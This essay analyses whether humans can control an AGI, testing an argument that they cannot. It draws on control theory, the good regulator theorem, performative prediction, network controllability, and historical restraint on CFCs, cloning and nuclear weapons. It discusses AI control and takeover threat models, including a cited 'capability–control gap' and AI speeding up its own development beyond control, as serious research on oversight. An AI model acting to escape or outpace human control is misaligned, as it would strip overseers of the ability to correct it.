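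An army can have control in Chin and colleagues' sense without meeting this standard. For example, an army might have a missile that always destroys the building its operator selects but that no one can call off after launch. If the people inside surrender a minute after launch, the army has a strong reason not to destroy the building, but the missile hits it anyway. The operator has reliably achieved a goal with a weapon that does not respond to reasons.

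Conversely, people can have meaningful control over a machine without reliably achieving their goal. A surgeon who uses a robot to attempt a risky operation may understand the machine, be able to stop it for any good reason, and take full responsibility for the result. The patient may still have only a one in three chance of surviving.

Premise 4 concerns reliable achievement. Knowing who was to blame would be little comfort if an AGI harmed everyone. But responsiveness to reasons still matters to a designer, because people's reasons change, and an AGI that kept pursuing its original goal could become harmful as circumstances changed.

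### Perturbation and attunement

Some social theorists think it is a mistake to look for a better definition of control because nobody controls social systems in any sense. Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec, whose 2025 paper Chin and colleagues discuss, agree with Niklas Luhmann that outsiders can "perturb" a social system but never dictate its response. Watson and Brezovec say that political systems "defy managerial control" and behave more like turbulent ecologies than machines.

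Watson extends the idea to technologies. According to the University of Cambridge, he thinks that a technology, like a social system, responds only to inputs that are meaningful in terms of its own internal code. Luhmann's example was the law, which classifies actions only as legal or illegal. *The role of generative AI in academic and scientific authorship* (Watson, Brezovec and Romic, 2025) also takes this approach to scientific publishing.

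Watson and Brezovec recommend replacing control with "attunement", in which people observe how a system works and intervene in ways that fit its own logic, by shaping conditions rather than giving orders. Chin and colleagues reply that this closely resembles what they call indirect control. The delivery company offers its drivers a bonus for punctual deliveries instead of physically controlling them, and the drivers respond for reasons of their own. Chin and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is largely one of framing, since one side stresses the limits on outsiders and the other stresses what outsiders can still achieve.

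Kimmel (2023), in *Inviting systemic self-organization*, describes much the same activity. He says that people who deal skilfully with complex systems are "riding on" the systems' own dynamics and not working against them. He avoids the word "control" for this but is willing to use the related term regulation.

Still, the dispute is partly factual, because attunement may or may not work reliably. A parliament that lowers a speed limit doesn't dictate any court's judgment. It can count on the courts to apply the new limit because they respond in their own terms, by asking whether a driver broke the law. So a system can determine its own response even when others can predict and arrange that response. The parliament may have much less success at making people drive considerately, since it has no dependable way to do this. Watson and Brezovec's argument shows that influence on social systems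 passes through the systems' own workings, but Premise 2 also requires that such influence is never reliable enough to secure a chosen result.

### Influence, prediction, ownership and vetoes

People easily mistake influence for control. Someone who influences an outcome makes a difference to it but can't reliably bring about the result they choose. A central bank, for example, has fairly direct control over short-term interest rates and uses them to influence inflation. The effects take many months, during which a war or a bad harvest can push prices the other way. In October 2022 British inflation reached 11.1%, although the Bank of England's target was 2%. A central bank may still control inflation over several years, if it can reliably bring the rate back towards its target in that time.

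Parents are in a similar position. They can usually get a six-year-old to school on time, and they influence what kind of adult the child becomes, but they cannot choose that adult's politics or career. The child has goals too, and gains more ways to pursue them with age. A person can therefore lose control over another without anyone taking it. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that AI could disrupt people's ability to achieve their goals without gaining control of anything itself.

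People can predict things they cannot control. A ship's pilot, a local expert who boards a ship to guide it through difficult waters, knows when high tide will come but cannot change it. Knowing the time still helps the pilot control the ship, because a deep vessel can cross a sandbank at high tide that it would strike a few hours later. Likewise, people may be unable to change a powerful force in their society but still achieve their goals by timing their actions around it.

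The pilot steers the ship but does not own it. The company that owns it may be on another continent, but it has control at a higher level because it decides which ports the ship visits. An owner can lack even this higher-level control. The British government owns the Bank of England, but an independent committee sets the interest rate. A company that owns an AI model has the legal right to decide how to use it, but the model may not do what the company wants.

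A veto is the power to stop something. A ship's captain can normally overrule the pilot and forbid a turn onto the rocks, but somebody still has to find a safe course into harbour. A parent can forbid a teenager to go to one party without being able to choose the teenager's friends.

A veto is also useless to people who don't see what they are approving. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" tumbler promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. An AI tool had reportedly written the slogan, which many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues write that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without going through approval.

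Some accounts of control over AI concentrate on this power to stop things. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use "control" for society's combined capacity to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. They call the difference between AI's capabilities and this capacity the "capability–control gap", though they admit that neither has an agreed measure. They also argue that delegating decisions to AI is not enough to disempower people, who may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

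Making an AGI friendly requires more than preventing harm, because an AGI that people have switched off helps nobody. However, a veto can amount to control if its holder can keep rejecting proposals until a good one comes along. An employer who interviews enough applicants can fill a job well without having trained any of them. Developers could in principle choose an AGI the same way, by building many candidates and rejecting the bad ones, but only if they could tell from a candidate's behaviour in tests what it would do years later.

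## Whether a part can control the whole it belongs to

For centuries, engineers have built components that seem to control the systems they belong to. These are apparent counterexamples to premise 2 of the control argument, which is that no component can do this.

### Thermostats, governors and brains

A thermostat is part of a heated room, and it keeps the air close to the temperature on its dial. It does not control the humidity, the noise or who comes in, and it cannot keep the room warm if someone leaves the window open in January.

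The centrifugal governor is an older example. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015), millers used it from the 17th century to regulate the pressure and distance between millstones, and James Watt used it to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of heavy balls around a shaft. When it runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and move a lever that lets less steam into the cylinder, so the engine slows down. The governor controls the engine's speed, but not what the engine drives or when its bearings wear out.

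A defender of premise 2 could object that these devices do not set goals, which Chin and colleagues consider necessary for control. On this view the householder controls the temperature and the thermostat is only a tool. But a brain does set goals, even though it is part of a body and dies without the oxygen the body supplies. A person can decide to stand up, learn to swim or give up smoking, and often succeed, but cannot choose their height or stop a tumour growing just by deciding to.

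Each of these parts controls some features of the whole but not others. No controller, inside or outside the whole, controls everything. Premise 4 does not require total control, because the designer of a friendly AGI needs to control the AGI's long-run conduct, not everything else in the economy. To support the argument's conclusion, premise 2 has to rule out control of particular important features.

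### A model of control from inside

Suppose that a country's courts have a backlog of y thousand cases, which grows by 10% a year if nobody intervenes because delays lead to extra hearings. The court administration is part of the legal system, and its efforts change the backlog by x thousand cases a year. Then

y(t+1) = 1.1y(t) + x(t).

If the administration clears extra cases equal to 30% of the backlog each year, then x(t) = −0.3y(t), and

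y(t+1) = 1.1y(t) − 0.3y(t) = 0.8y(t).

A backlog of 2,000 cases falls to 1,600, then to 1,280, and keeps shrinking towards zero. The administration doesn't need to know exactly how fast the backlog would otherwise grow, because the same rule works for any growth rate below 30%.

Now suppose there are only enough judges to clear 1,000 extra cases a year, so x cannot go below −1. The backlog then falls only if 1.1y − 1 is less than y, which means y must be below 10. A backlog of 9,000 cases falls to 8,900 and then to 8,790, and the courts clear the last of it in the 25th year. A backlog of 11,000 grows to 11,100 and then to 11,210, and the administration cannot stop it from growing.

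The equation does not depend on whether x comes from inside or outside the legal system. A foreign agency that could clear 1,000 cases a year would fail at the same point. So control depends on the controller's capacity, not on whether the controller is part of the system.

However, being a part can reduce capacity, because parts often draw their resources from the system they are trying to control. Suppose that every 1,000 cases in the backlog occupy staff who could otherwise have cleared 50 cases a year. The administration can then clear at most 1 − 0.05y thousand cases a year, and the largest backlog it can control falls from 10,000 cases to about 6,700. An outside agency with its own staff would not have this handicap. But the administration can still control any backlog below the new limit, so the handicap makes control from inside harder, not impossible.

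Capacity also has to be judged against possible disturbances. In the version with a limit of 10,000, a backlog of 8,000 would normally fall to 7,800 the next year. If a change in the law brings in 3,000 unexpected cases, the backlog rises to 10,800 instead, and the administration can no longer bring it down.

### Whether a controller needs a copy of the whole

A more ambitious defence of premise 2 is that a part would need a full model of the whole to control it. But the whole includes the part and the model it holds, so the model would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England laid out on English soil. The map would have to show itself as a smaller map, which would have to show a still smaller one.

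A finite part cannot have a full model of a larger whole because it has fewer possible states than the whole. If a part can be in 10 states and the rest of the system can also be in 10, the whole can be in 10 × 10 = 100 states. The part can hold only 10 different records, so it cannot have a separate record for each state of the whole.

This matters only if control requires a full model. Conant and Ashby (1970) make the best-known argument that it does in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They claim that if a regulator works as well as possible and is no more complicated than necessary, its structure must match that of the system it regulates. If every controller had to match the whole system in this way, no part could control the whole.

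The theorem does not show that a regulator must contain a complete copy of the system it controls. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby never prove the claim in their title. Their proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and by "model" they mean roughly a coarse-grained version of the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat, which needs a way to bring the temperature back to its setting but does not need a copy of the room.

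Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that applies to all good regulators. They start with an agent, its environment, and a "good set" of combinations of their states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of the combinations in the good set form a group that the system never leaves once inside. The theorem is that an observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief about the environment. These beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new information, and they always imply that the agent is succeeding.

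For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It switches the heater off at 25 and on again at 19. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. While the heater is on, we can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and while it is off, between 20 and 25. The thermostat has only two states, and these two vague beliefs are the only model it needs to keep the room in range.

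The model can be even simpler. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one unchanging belief, and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They stress that these beliefs are an observer's interpretation and that another observer could interpret the same device differently.

Their theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its body temperature steady. Even then, the model is of the animal's environment. A part can therefore regulate a whole that includes itself without modeling itself, so Royce's endless series of maps does not arise. Similarly, the court administration needs to know roughly how large the backlog is, but not what every judge is thinking.

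### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some kinds of control require prediction, and a part's prediction may change the outcome, unlike an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Suppose a machine has to announce whether a lamp will be on or off in a minute, and an electrician has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever the machine announces. The machine will be wrong however much it knows, although someone who kept their prediction secret could be right every time. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine that obeys the deterministic laws of classical physics could not predict all of its own future states.

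The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was hopeless for a related reason. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued in 1928 that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. For instance, drivers who hear that a road will be quiet may all choose it and make it busy.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying elections, showed that a public forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Let the forecast ŷ and the outcome y both be numbers between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the value of y when someone publishes ŷ. A forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, at least one correct forecast exists. Since R(0) is at least 0 and R(1)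 is at most 1, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below as ŷ rises from 0 to 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a formula that we can use to see this in an election. A candidate's supporters may stay at home if victory looks certain. Let p be the candidate's chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and let p̂ be the published forecast. The candidate's chance then becomes

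0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(p̂ − 0.5)².

If p is 90% and the forecaster publishes 90%, w is 0.64 and the candidate's chance falls to about 64%, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 78% instead, the chance becomes 78%.

The lamp's response jumps from one extreme to the other, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that several authors, including Henshel in 1995, consider continuous responses unrealistic in social life and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. A candidate who will withdraw if a forecast drops below 30% produces a jump. But when an outcome depends on millions of people who change their minds at different points, the individual jumps may largely average out.

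The theorem also gives no method for finding the correct forecast, which depends on how people will respond. Research on "performative prediction", which Perdomo and colleagues began in 2020, shows that repeated correction sometimes finds it. Suppose a website predicts the average price of a flat, and sellers respond so that the actual average, in thousands of pounds, is 100 plus half the prediction. If the website first predicts 100, the average turns out to be 150. It then predicts 150 and gets 175, and further corrections approach the correct forecast of 200. If sellers responded three times as strongly, the predictions would be 100, 250 and 475, and would keep rising.

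In general, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining of a predictive model settles if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the model's errors increase as it moves away from the best fit, and β how sensitive the fitting is to changes in the data. In the example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the model reaches a stable point, where it is the best fit to the data it helped to produce. Another model might still do better by producing data that are easier to predict.

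Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well. A video platform can learn what its users like, or it can steer them towards videos whose success it can predict. Only a predictor inside the system can steer in this way, and steering can amount to control if it works reliably.

A forecaster may even be able to choose between outcomes, if each forecast would come true when people believed it. For example, if depositors expect a bank to survive, they leave their money in it and it survives, but if they expect it to fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) cites economists who explain currency and debt crises this way, though it also quotes Paul Krugman's view that the currency crises of the 1990s are weaker evidence for the idea than some researchers claim.

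This power could be dangerous in the wrong hands. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes forecasting procedures that remove the forecaster's incentive to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast to another. The forecast that the forecaster reaches then depends on accidents such as where it started. So the effect of forecasts on society sometimes prevents a part from predicting the whole, but at other times gives it a means of control.

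### How few nodes can steer a network

Even a part with plenty of power and information might not be connected to the whole in a way that lets it steer. Kalman's test settles this when we know a system's equations, but nobody knows the exact strength of every tie between people. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, avoided this problem by asking whether a network is "structurally controllable", meaning that it would pass Kalman's test for some choice of strengths for its existing links. If it passes for one choice, it passes for almost all of them.

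They then calculated the smallest number of "driver nodes", the nodes that must be controlled with separate signals to steer the whole network. In a chain, where each node affects the next, controlling the first node is enough. A star, where one central node affects three others, needs three drivers: the centre and two of the outer nodes. The centre cannot set the three outer nodes separately because they all receive its signal at the same time.

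For larger networks, they used a rule based on matching. Choose as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that none of these links points to needs its own signal. Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership of US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
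| Trust between voters on Wikipedia | 7,115 | 66.6% |
| Mobile-phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Trust between users of Slashdot, a technology website | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that social networks need some of the smallest shares of drivers, which surprised them because people seem hard to control. They concluded that "a few individuals could in principle control the whole system". In the manufacturing company, one person would be enough. But the 4.5% needed in the Slashdot network is about 3,700 people, and the Wikipedia network needs two thirds of its members as drivers. The drivers also tend not to be the best-connected nodes.

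In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) object that these figures depend on the model's unrealistic default assumption that a node changes only when another node or an outside signal changes it. Real nodes usually have dynamics of their own: a neuron returns to its resting level after a signal, and molecules in a cell break down. Once Cowan and colleagues included such dynamics, a single signal was enough for structural control of any network.

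An example with two towns shows why. A broadcaster sends both towns the same message u(t), and their enthusiasm for some cause, x₁ and x₂, fades at different rates:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.8x₂(t) + u(t)

The towns have no contact with each other. In Kalman's test, B is the column (1, 1) and AB is (0.5, 0.8). These are not multiples of each other, so the broadcaster can bring the towns to any two levels of enthusiasm. If both towns start at zero, a message of about −3.33 followed by one of about 2.67 leaves the first town at 1 and the second at 0, because the second town retains more of the negative message.

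If enthusiasm faded at the same rate in both towns, AB would be a multiple of B and the broadcaster could never make the towns differ. Liu and Barabási later used this point to defend the original figures, showing that a network whose nodes all have identical dynamics of their own needs exactly as many drivers as it would if the nodes had no such dynamics. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) likewise traces the single-signal result to the assumption that each node's own dynamics can vary independently of everything else.

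Cowan and colleagues themselves call the conclusion that one signal can control any network "neither reasonable nor practical". They think it is more important to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable. If the towns kept 50% and 51% of their enthusiasm from one step to the next, the broadcaster could still bring their enthusiasm to 1 and 0, but only with messages of −100 and 51. Real broadcasters may be unable to send messages that strong.

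The problem gets worse as networks grow. Liu and Barabási report that the worst-case effort of steering a network of N nodes grows roughly as e^N with one driver and as e^(N/D) with D drivers. For 100 nodes, this gives more than 10^43 with one driver and about 148 with 20. These figures show how quickly the effort grows, not its actual size, and some changes take far less. Spreading control over many nodes can thus make it feasible to steer a network that a single driver could not.

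A single signal is also not the same as a single person. *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (2018), a paper on a tiny worm's nervous system, notes that one version of the result assumes the same signal reaches every node directly. Cowan and colleagues also prove a version where the signal enters at fewer nodes, provided every other node lies downstream of at least one of them. In society, a sender with such reach would be more like a national broadcaster than an ordinary citizen.

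Keeping a network in a chosen state can take more inputs than getting it there. Cowan and colleagues point out that a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as the number of quantities it must hold at chosen values. A single tax might briefly bring both unemployment and inflation to their targets, but it normally could not keep both there. However, controllers rarely need to hold every quantity fixed. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* describes full control of most biological systems as neither feasible nor necessary.

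All these models assume that the driver nodes can send whatever signals the plan requires, but a real person in that position may be stopped from doing so. An employee who could in principle steer a company by giving colleagues strange instructions might be dismissed before the plan worked. The network results therefore show that a small part can be in the right place to steer a whole, but not that it has the freedom or strength to do so.

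### Hayek's planner and Ostrom's many centres

A society might also be too varied for any single part to regulate. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and would be out of date by the time the planner had collected it. Hayek thought prices solve this problem without anyone understanding the whole economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

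In terms of Ashby's law of requisite variety, the planner has too few responses for the disturbances an economy produces. This supports a limited version of premise 2, that no single part of a society can control the society's affairs in detail. Haff's stronger rule, that people cannot control a technological system with more behaviours than they have, does not follow, because many of the system's behaviours do not affect a given goal. Hayek himself thought governments could usefully shape general conditions, and in his 1974 Nobel lecture he compared this to a gardener tending plants.

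The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people do not have to choose between one central regulator and none. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and water supplies for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Villagers could easily check whether their neighbours were obeying it. Ostrom called systems with many centres of decision "polycentric", and argued that larger problems often need local bodies nested within regional and national ones.

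Many controllers can together produce a far greater variety of responses than one. Suppose ten greenhouses lose different amounts of heat, and each has a heater with three settings. A central controller who must put all the heaters on the same setting has three possible responses. Ten gardeners who each set one heater can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and none of them needs to know what is happening in the other nine greenhouses.

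But this extra variety helps only if the centres' decisions fit together. Ten gardeners who share one fuel tank might each keep their own plants warm until the fuel runs out and all the plants freeze. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, and ways to monitor members and punish rule-breakers. Communities are less likely to have these when a problem crosses many borders and those who cause it cannot easily see or punish one another. Her cases therefore show only that people can sometimes control together what none of them could control alone.

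### The version of premise 2 that survives

Some parts can control important features of the whole they belong to, but no part can control every feature of a large system. A part can control a particular feature only if it has enough information, the right connections and enough strength to overcome opposing forces. Being inside the system may make these harder to get, and for most details of an economy, no single person or institution has them.

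In this form, premise 2 does not follow from the meanings of "component" and "control", so the idea of humans designing a friendly AGI does not contradict itself. The control argument needs the further factual claim that people cannot control an AGI's long-run conduct, even acting together through their companies, governments and international agreements. Hayek's argument does not establish this, because securing one broad outcome can require far less variety than managing every detail of an economy. Ostrom's villages do not refute it either, since people competing to build an AGI may be less able to restrain one another than neighbours who share a pasture. Whether people can control an AGI may also depend on when they act, just as the court administration could clear a backlog of 9,000 cases but not one of 11,000.

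## Whether societies have steered their technologies

The meaning of "component" doesn't rule out people controlling a system they belong to, but they might still have failed every time they tried. Their record with technology is mixed. Governments have phased out almost all the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, but nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some writers think the successes are minor exceptions and that technology develops regardless of what anyone wants.

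### The case for autonomous technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the classic statement of this view in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean all the methods that people arrive at rationally and value for their efficiency, including management and propaganda as well as machines. He thought technique had become autonomous because people have no real choice once one method proves more efficient. Surgeons will adopt an operation that saves four patients in ten over one that saves three, and in Ellul's view they no more choose this than they choose whether four is greater than three. But in a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that things would go as he described unless people asserted themselves or some unforeseen event intervened.

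The American political theorist Langdon Winner was more careful in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described a drift in which many people make deliberate choices but nobody chooses the combined result. He did not think machines had a will of their own. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, an electricity company that has built too many power stations may start persuading its customers to use more electricity. Winner thought people could still intervene, but only if they examined their technologies far more deliberately than they usually do.

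Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, go further than either in their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written". They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides now. In a passage that *Water Above the Ocean* quotes, they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but cannot stop it from reaching the valley floor.

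These writers make different claims that are easy to confuse: that nobody chose an outcome, that nobody could have changed it, or that changing it would have taken great effort or sacrifice. Nobody chose English spelling as a whole, but people could reform it. Turkey replaced its alphabet in 1928, which left most later Turks unable to read older books. Winner's drift is about outcomes that nobody chose, but Premise 2 requires outcomes that nobody could have changed, or could have changed only with more effort or sacrifice than anyone could manage.

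### What simultaneous invention shows

Determinists often point out that different people invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with electricity. Both were 22, according to Beck's *Hall and Héroult and the Discovery of Aluminum Electrolysis*. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium.

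However, both men were part of a much larger programme of aluminium research that began in the 1850s, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science. Their coinciding discoveries show that no single inventor controlled whether the process appeared. No government tried to restrict the whole programme, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if one had.

Barnett and his co-founders also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids and tax officials when they met in 1519. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, though Drago thinks people could still have used wheelbarrows. There is no evidence that the Aztecs decided against carts, so this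 is not a case of steering. But it shows that a society can have an invention for centuries without putting it to practical use, which leaves room to control a technology after it is invented.

The Mechanize essay mainly argues that bans fail whenever a technology offers an overwhelming advantage. Societies could restrict nuclear power, it argues, because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

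Drago objects that nothing could refute this claim, because whenever people give up a technology, defenders can reply that the technology's advantage was not overwhelming. He also argues that societies can help develop substitutes. Solar panels cost over $100 per watt in 1976, in today's money, and less than 50 cents by 2019, partly because governments subsidised them for decades before they could compete with coal. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity's ability to act together can change, so past failures to coordinate may be a poor guide to the future.

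A technology's effects may not be inevitable, even if its arrival is. Almost every country has cars, but Americans are about five times as likely as Swedes to die on the road. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, seems to take a similar view of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Later that year, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risks depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do. These two claims are compatible, but the control argument holds only if the second is false.

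### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrialised countries to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

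Governments soon tightened the treaty. Industrialised countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

Several conditions helped. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Treaty members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. Richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer members' costs. Scientists could check the results by measuring the gases in the air.

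In 1987 manufacturers had no substitutes ready for many uses, so this was not the easy case that a determinist might claim. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980 because it saw no market for them, and resumed it when regulation began to look likely. The prospect of a ban therefore helped produce the substitutes that made the ban affordable.

Some people violated the ban on CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions had been rising since 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of violations because the damage depends on the total amount of gas. A ban on dangerous AGI might have to be much stricter, since a single secret project could cause the harm.

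### Human cloning and edited embryos

Scientists in Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal, in 1996. Many countries responded by banning the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration calling on all states to do so. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a human clone.

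Law is only part of the explanation. Cloning is dangerous for the offspring, and most animal attempts fail. When researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys by a similar method, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogates to get two healthy babies. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples have other ways of having children. A country also gives up no military advantage by banning cloning. The case is therefore good evidence that researchers worldwide can leave a possible technology alone, but weak evidence that they would if the rewards were large.

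Restraint has been less complete with germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The rules did not stop He, but there was no rush to imitate him.

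### Nuclear and biological weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to forgo them and accept inspections, and promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide, which makes inspection easier. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

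The treaty has also failed in important ways. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five countries that had the bomb when the treaty opened for signature has given it up.

Barnett and his co-founders are therefore right that nobody prevented nuclear weapons from being built. But if they mean that no country can forgo an overwhelming military advantage, they are wrong, because dozens of countries with the industry to build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. How reassuring this is about AGI depends on how many builders the world can tolerate. The nine nuclear powers have so far avoided nuclear war partly by deterring one another, but people might have no way to deter an unfriendly AGI.

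The record on biological weapons is worse. A 1972 convention prohibited countries from developing or stockpiling them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

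An agreement on AI could fail in the same way if nobody could check compliance. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks governments could do so because only a few companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI requires. He proposes limiting how much computation developers use and enforcing the limits through security features in the chips. Such limits would become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

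### Temptations that people have resisted

To test the determinists' claim, the research group AI Impacts started the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could expect substantial gains from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. It excludes technologies that people dropped merely because they were unprofitable.

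AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, among its cases and estimates its value at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition has held back even small experiments. In 2021 Sweden's space agency called off a balloon flight for a Harvard project after environmental groups and representatives of the indigenous Saami people objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

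An estimate like this partly answers Drago's complaint about unfalsifiable claims, because it does not treat adoption as evidence of a technology's value. But the benefits of a cooler planet would spread across the world, whereas a company that built an AGI could keep much of the profit. Geoengineering may also become harder to resist as the climate warms.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. In 2020 such trials might have shown sooner which COVID-19 vaccines worked, but no country used them to find out. If they would have saved lives, the restraint was a mistake. Turning away from nuclear power also led countries to burn more coal and gas. People can thus succeed in steering a technology and still steer it badly.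 This matters for premise 4 because a friendly AGI requires that the outcome be good, not only that people chose it.

### AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to work out how to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories warn that AI could soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it. They add that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

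A simple model shows how this pressure works. Suppose two companies can each pause or race, and the numbers show how good each result is for one of them:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paused. Suppose a law takes 2 points from any company that races. Racing then yields 2 if the rival pauses and 0 if it races, while pausing still yields 3 or 1, so both companies pause. Neither company chose the race or could end it alone, but a government could. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules similarly made it less attractive for countries to stay out.

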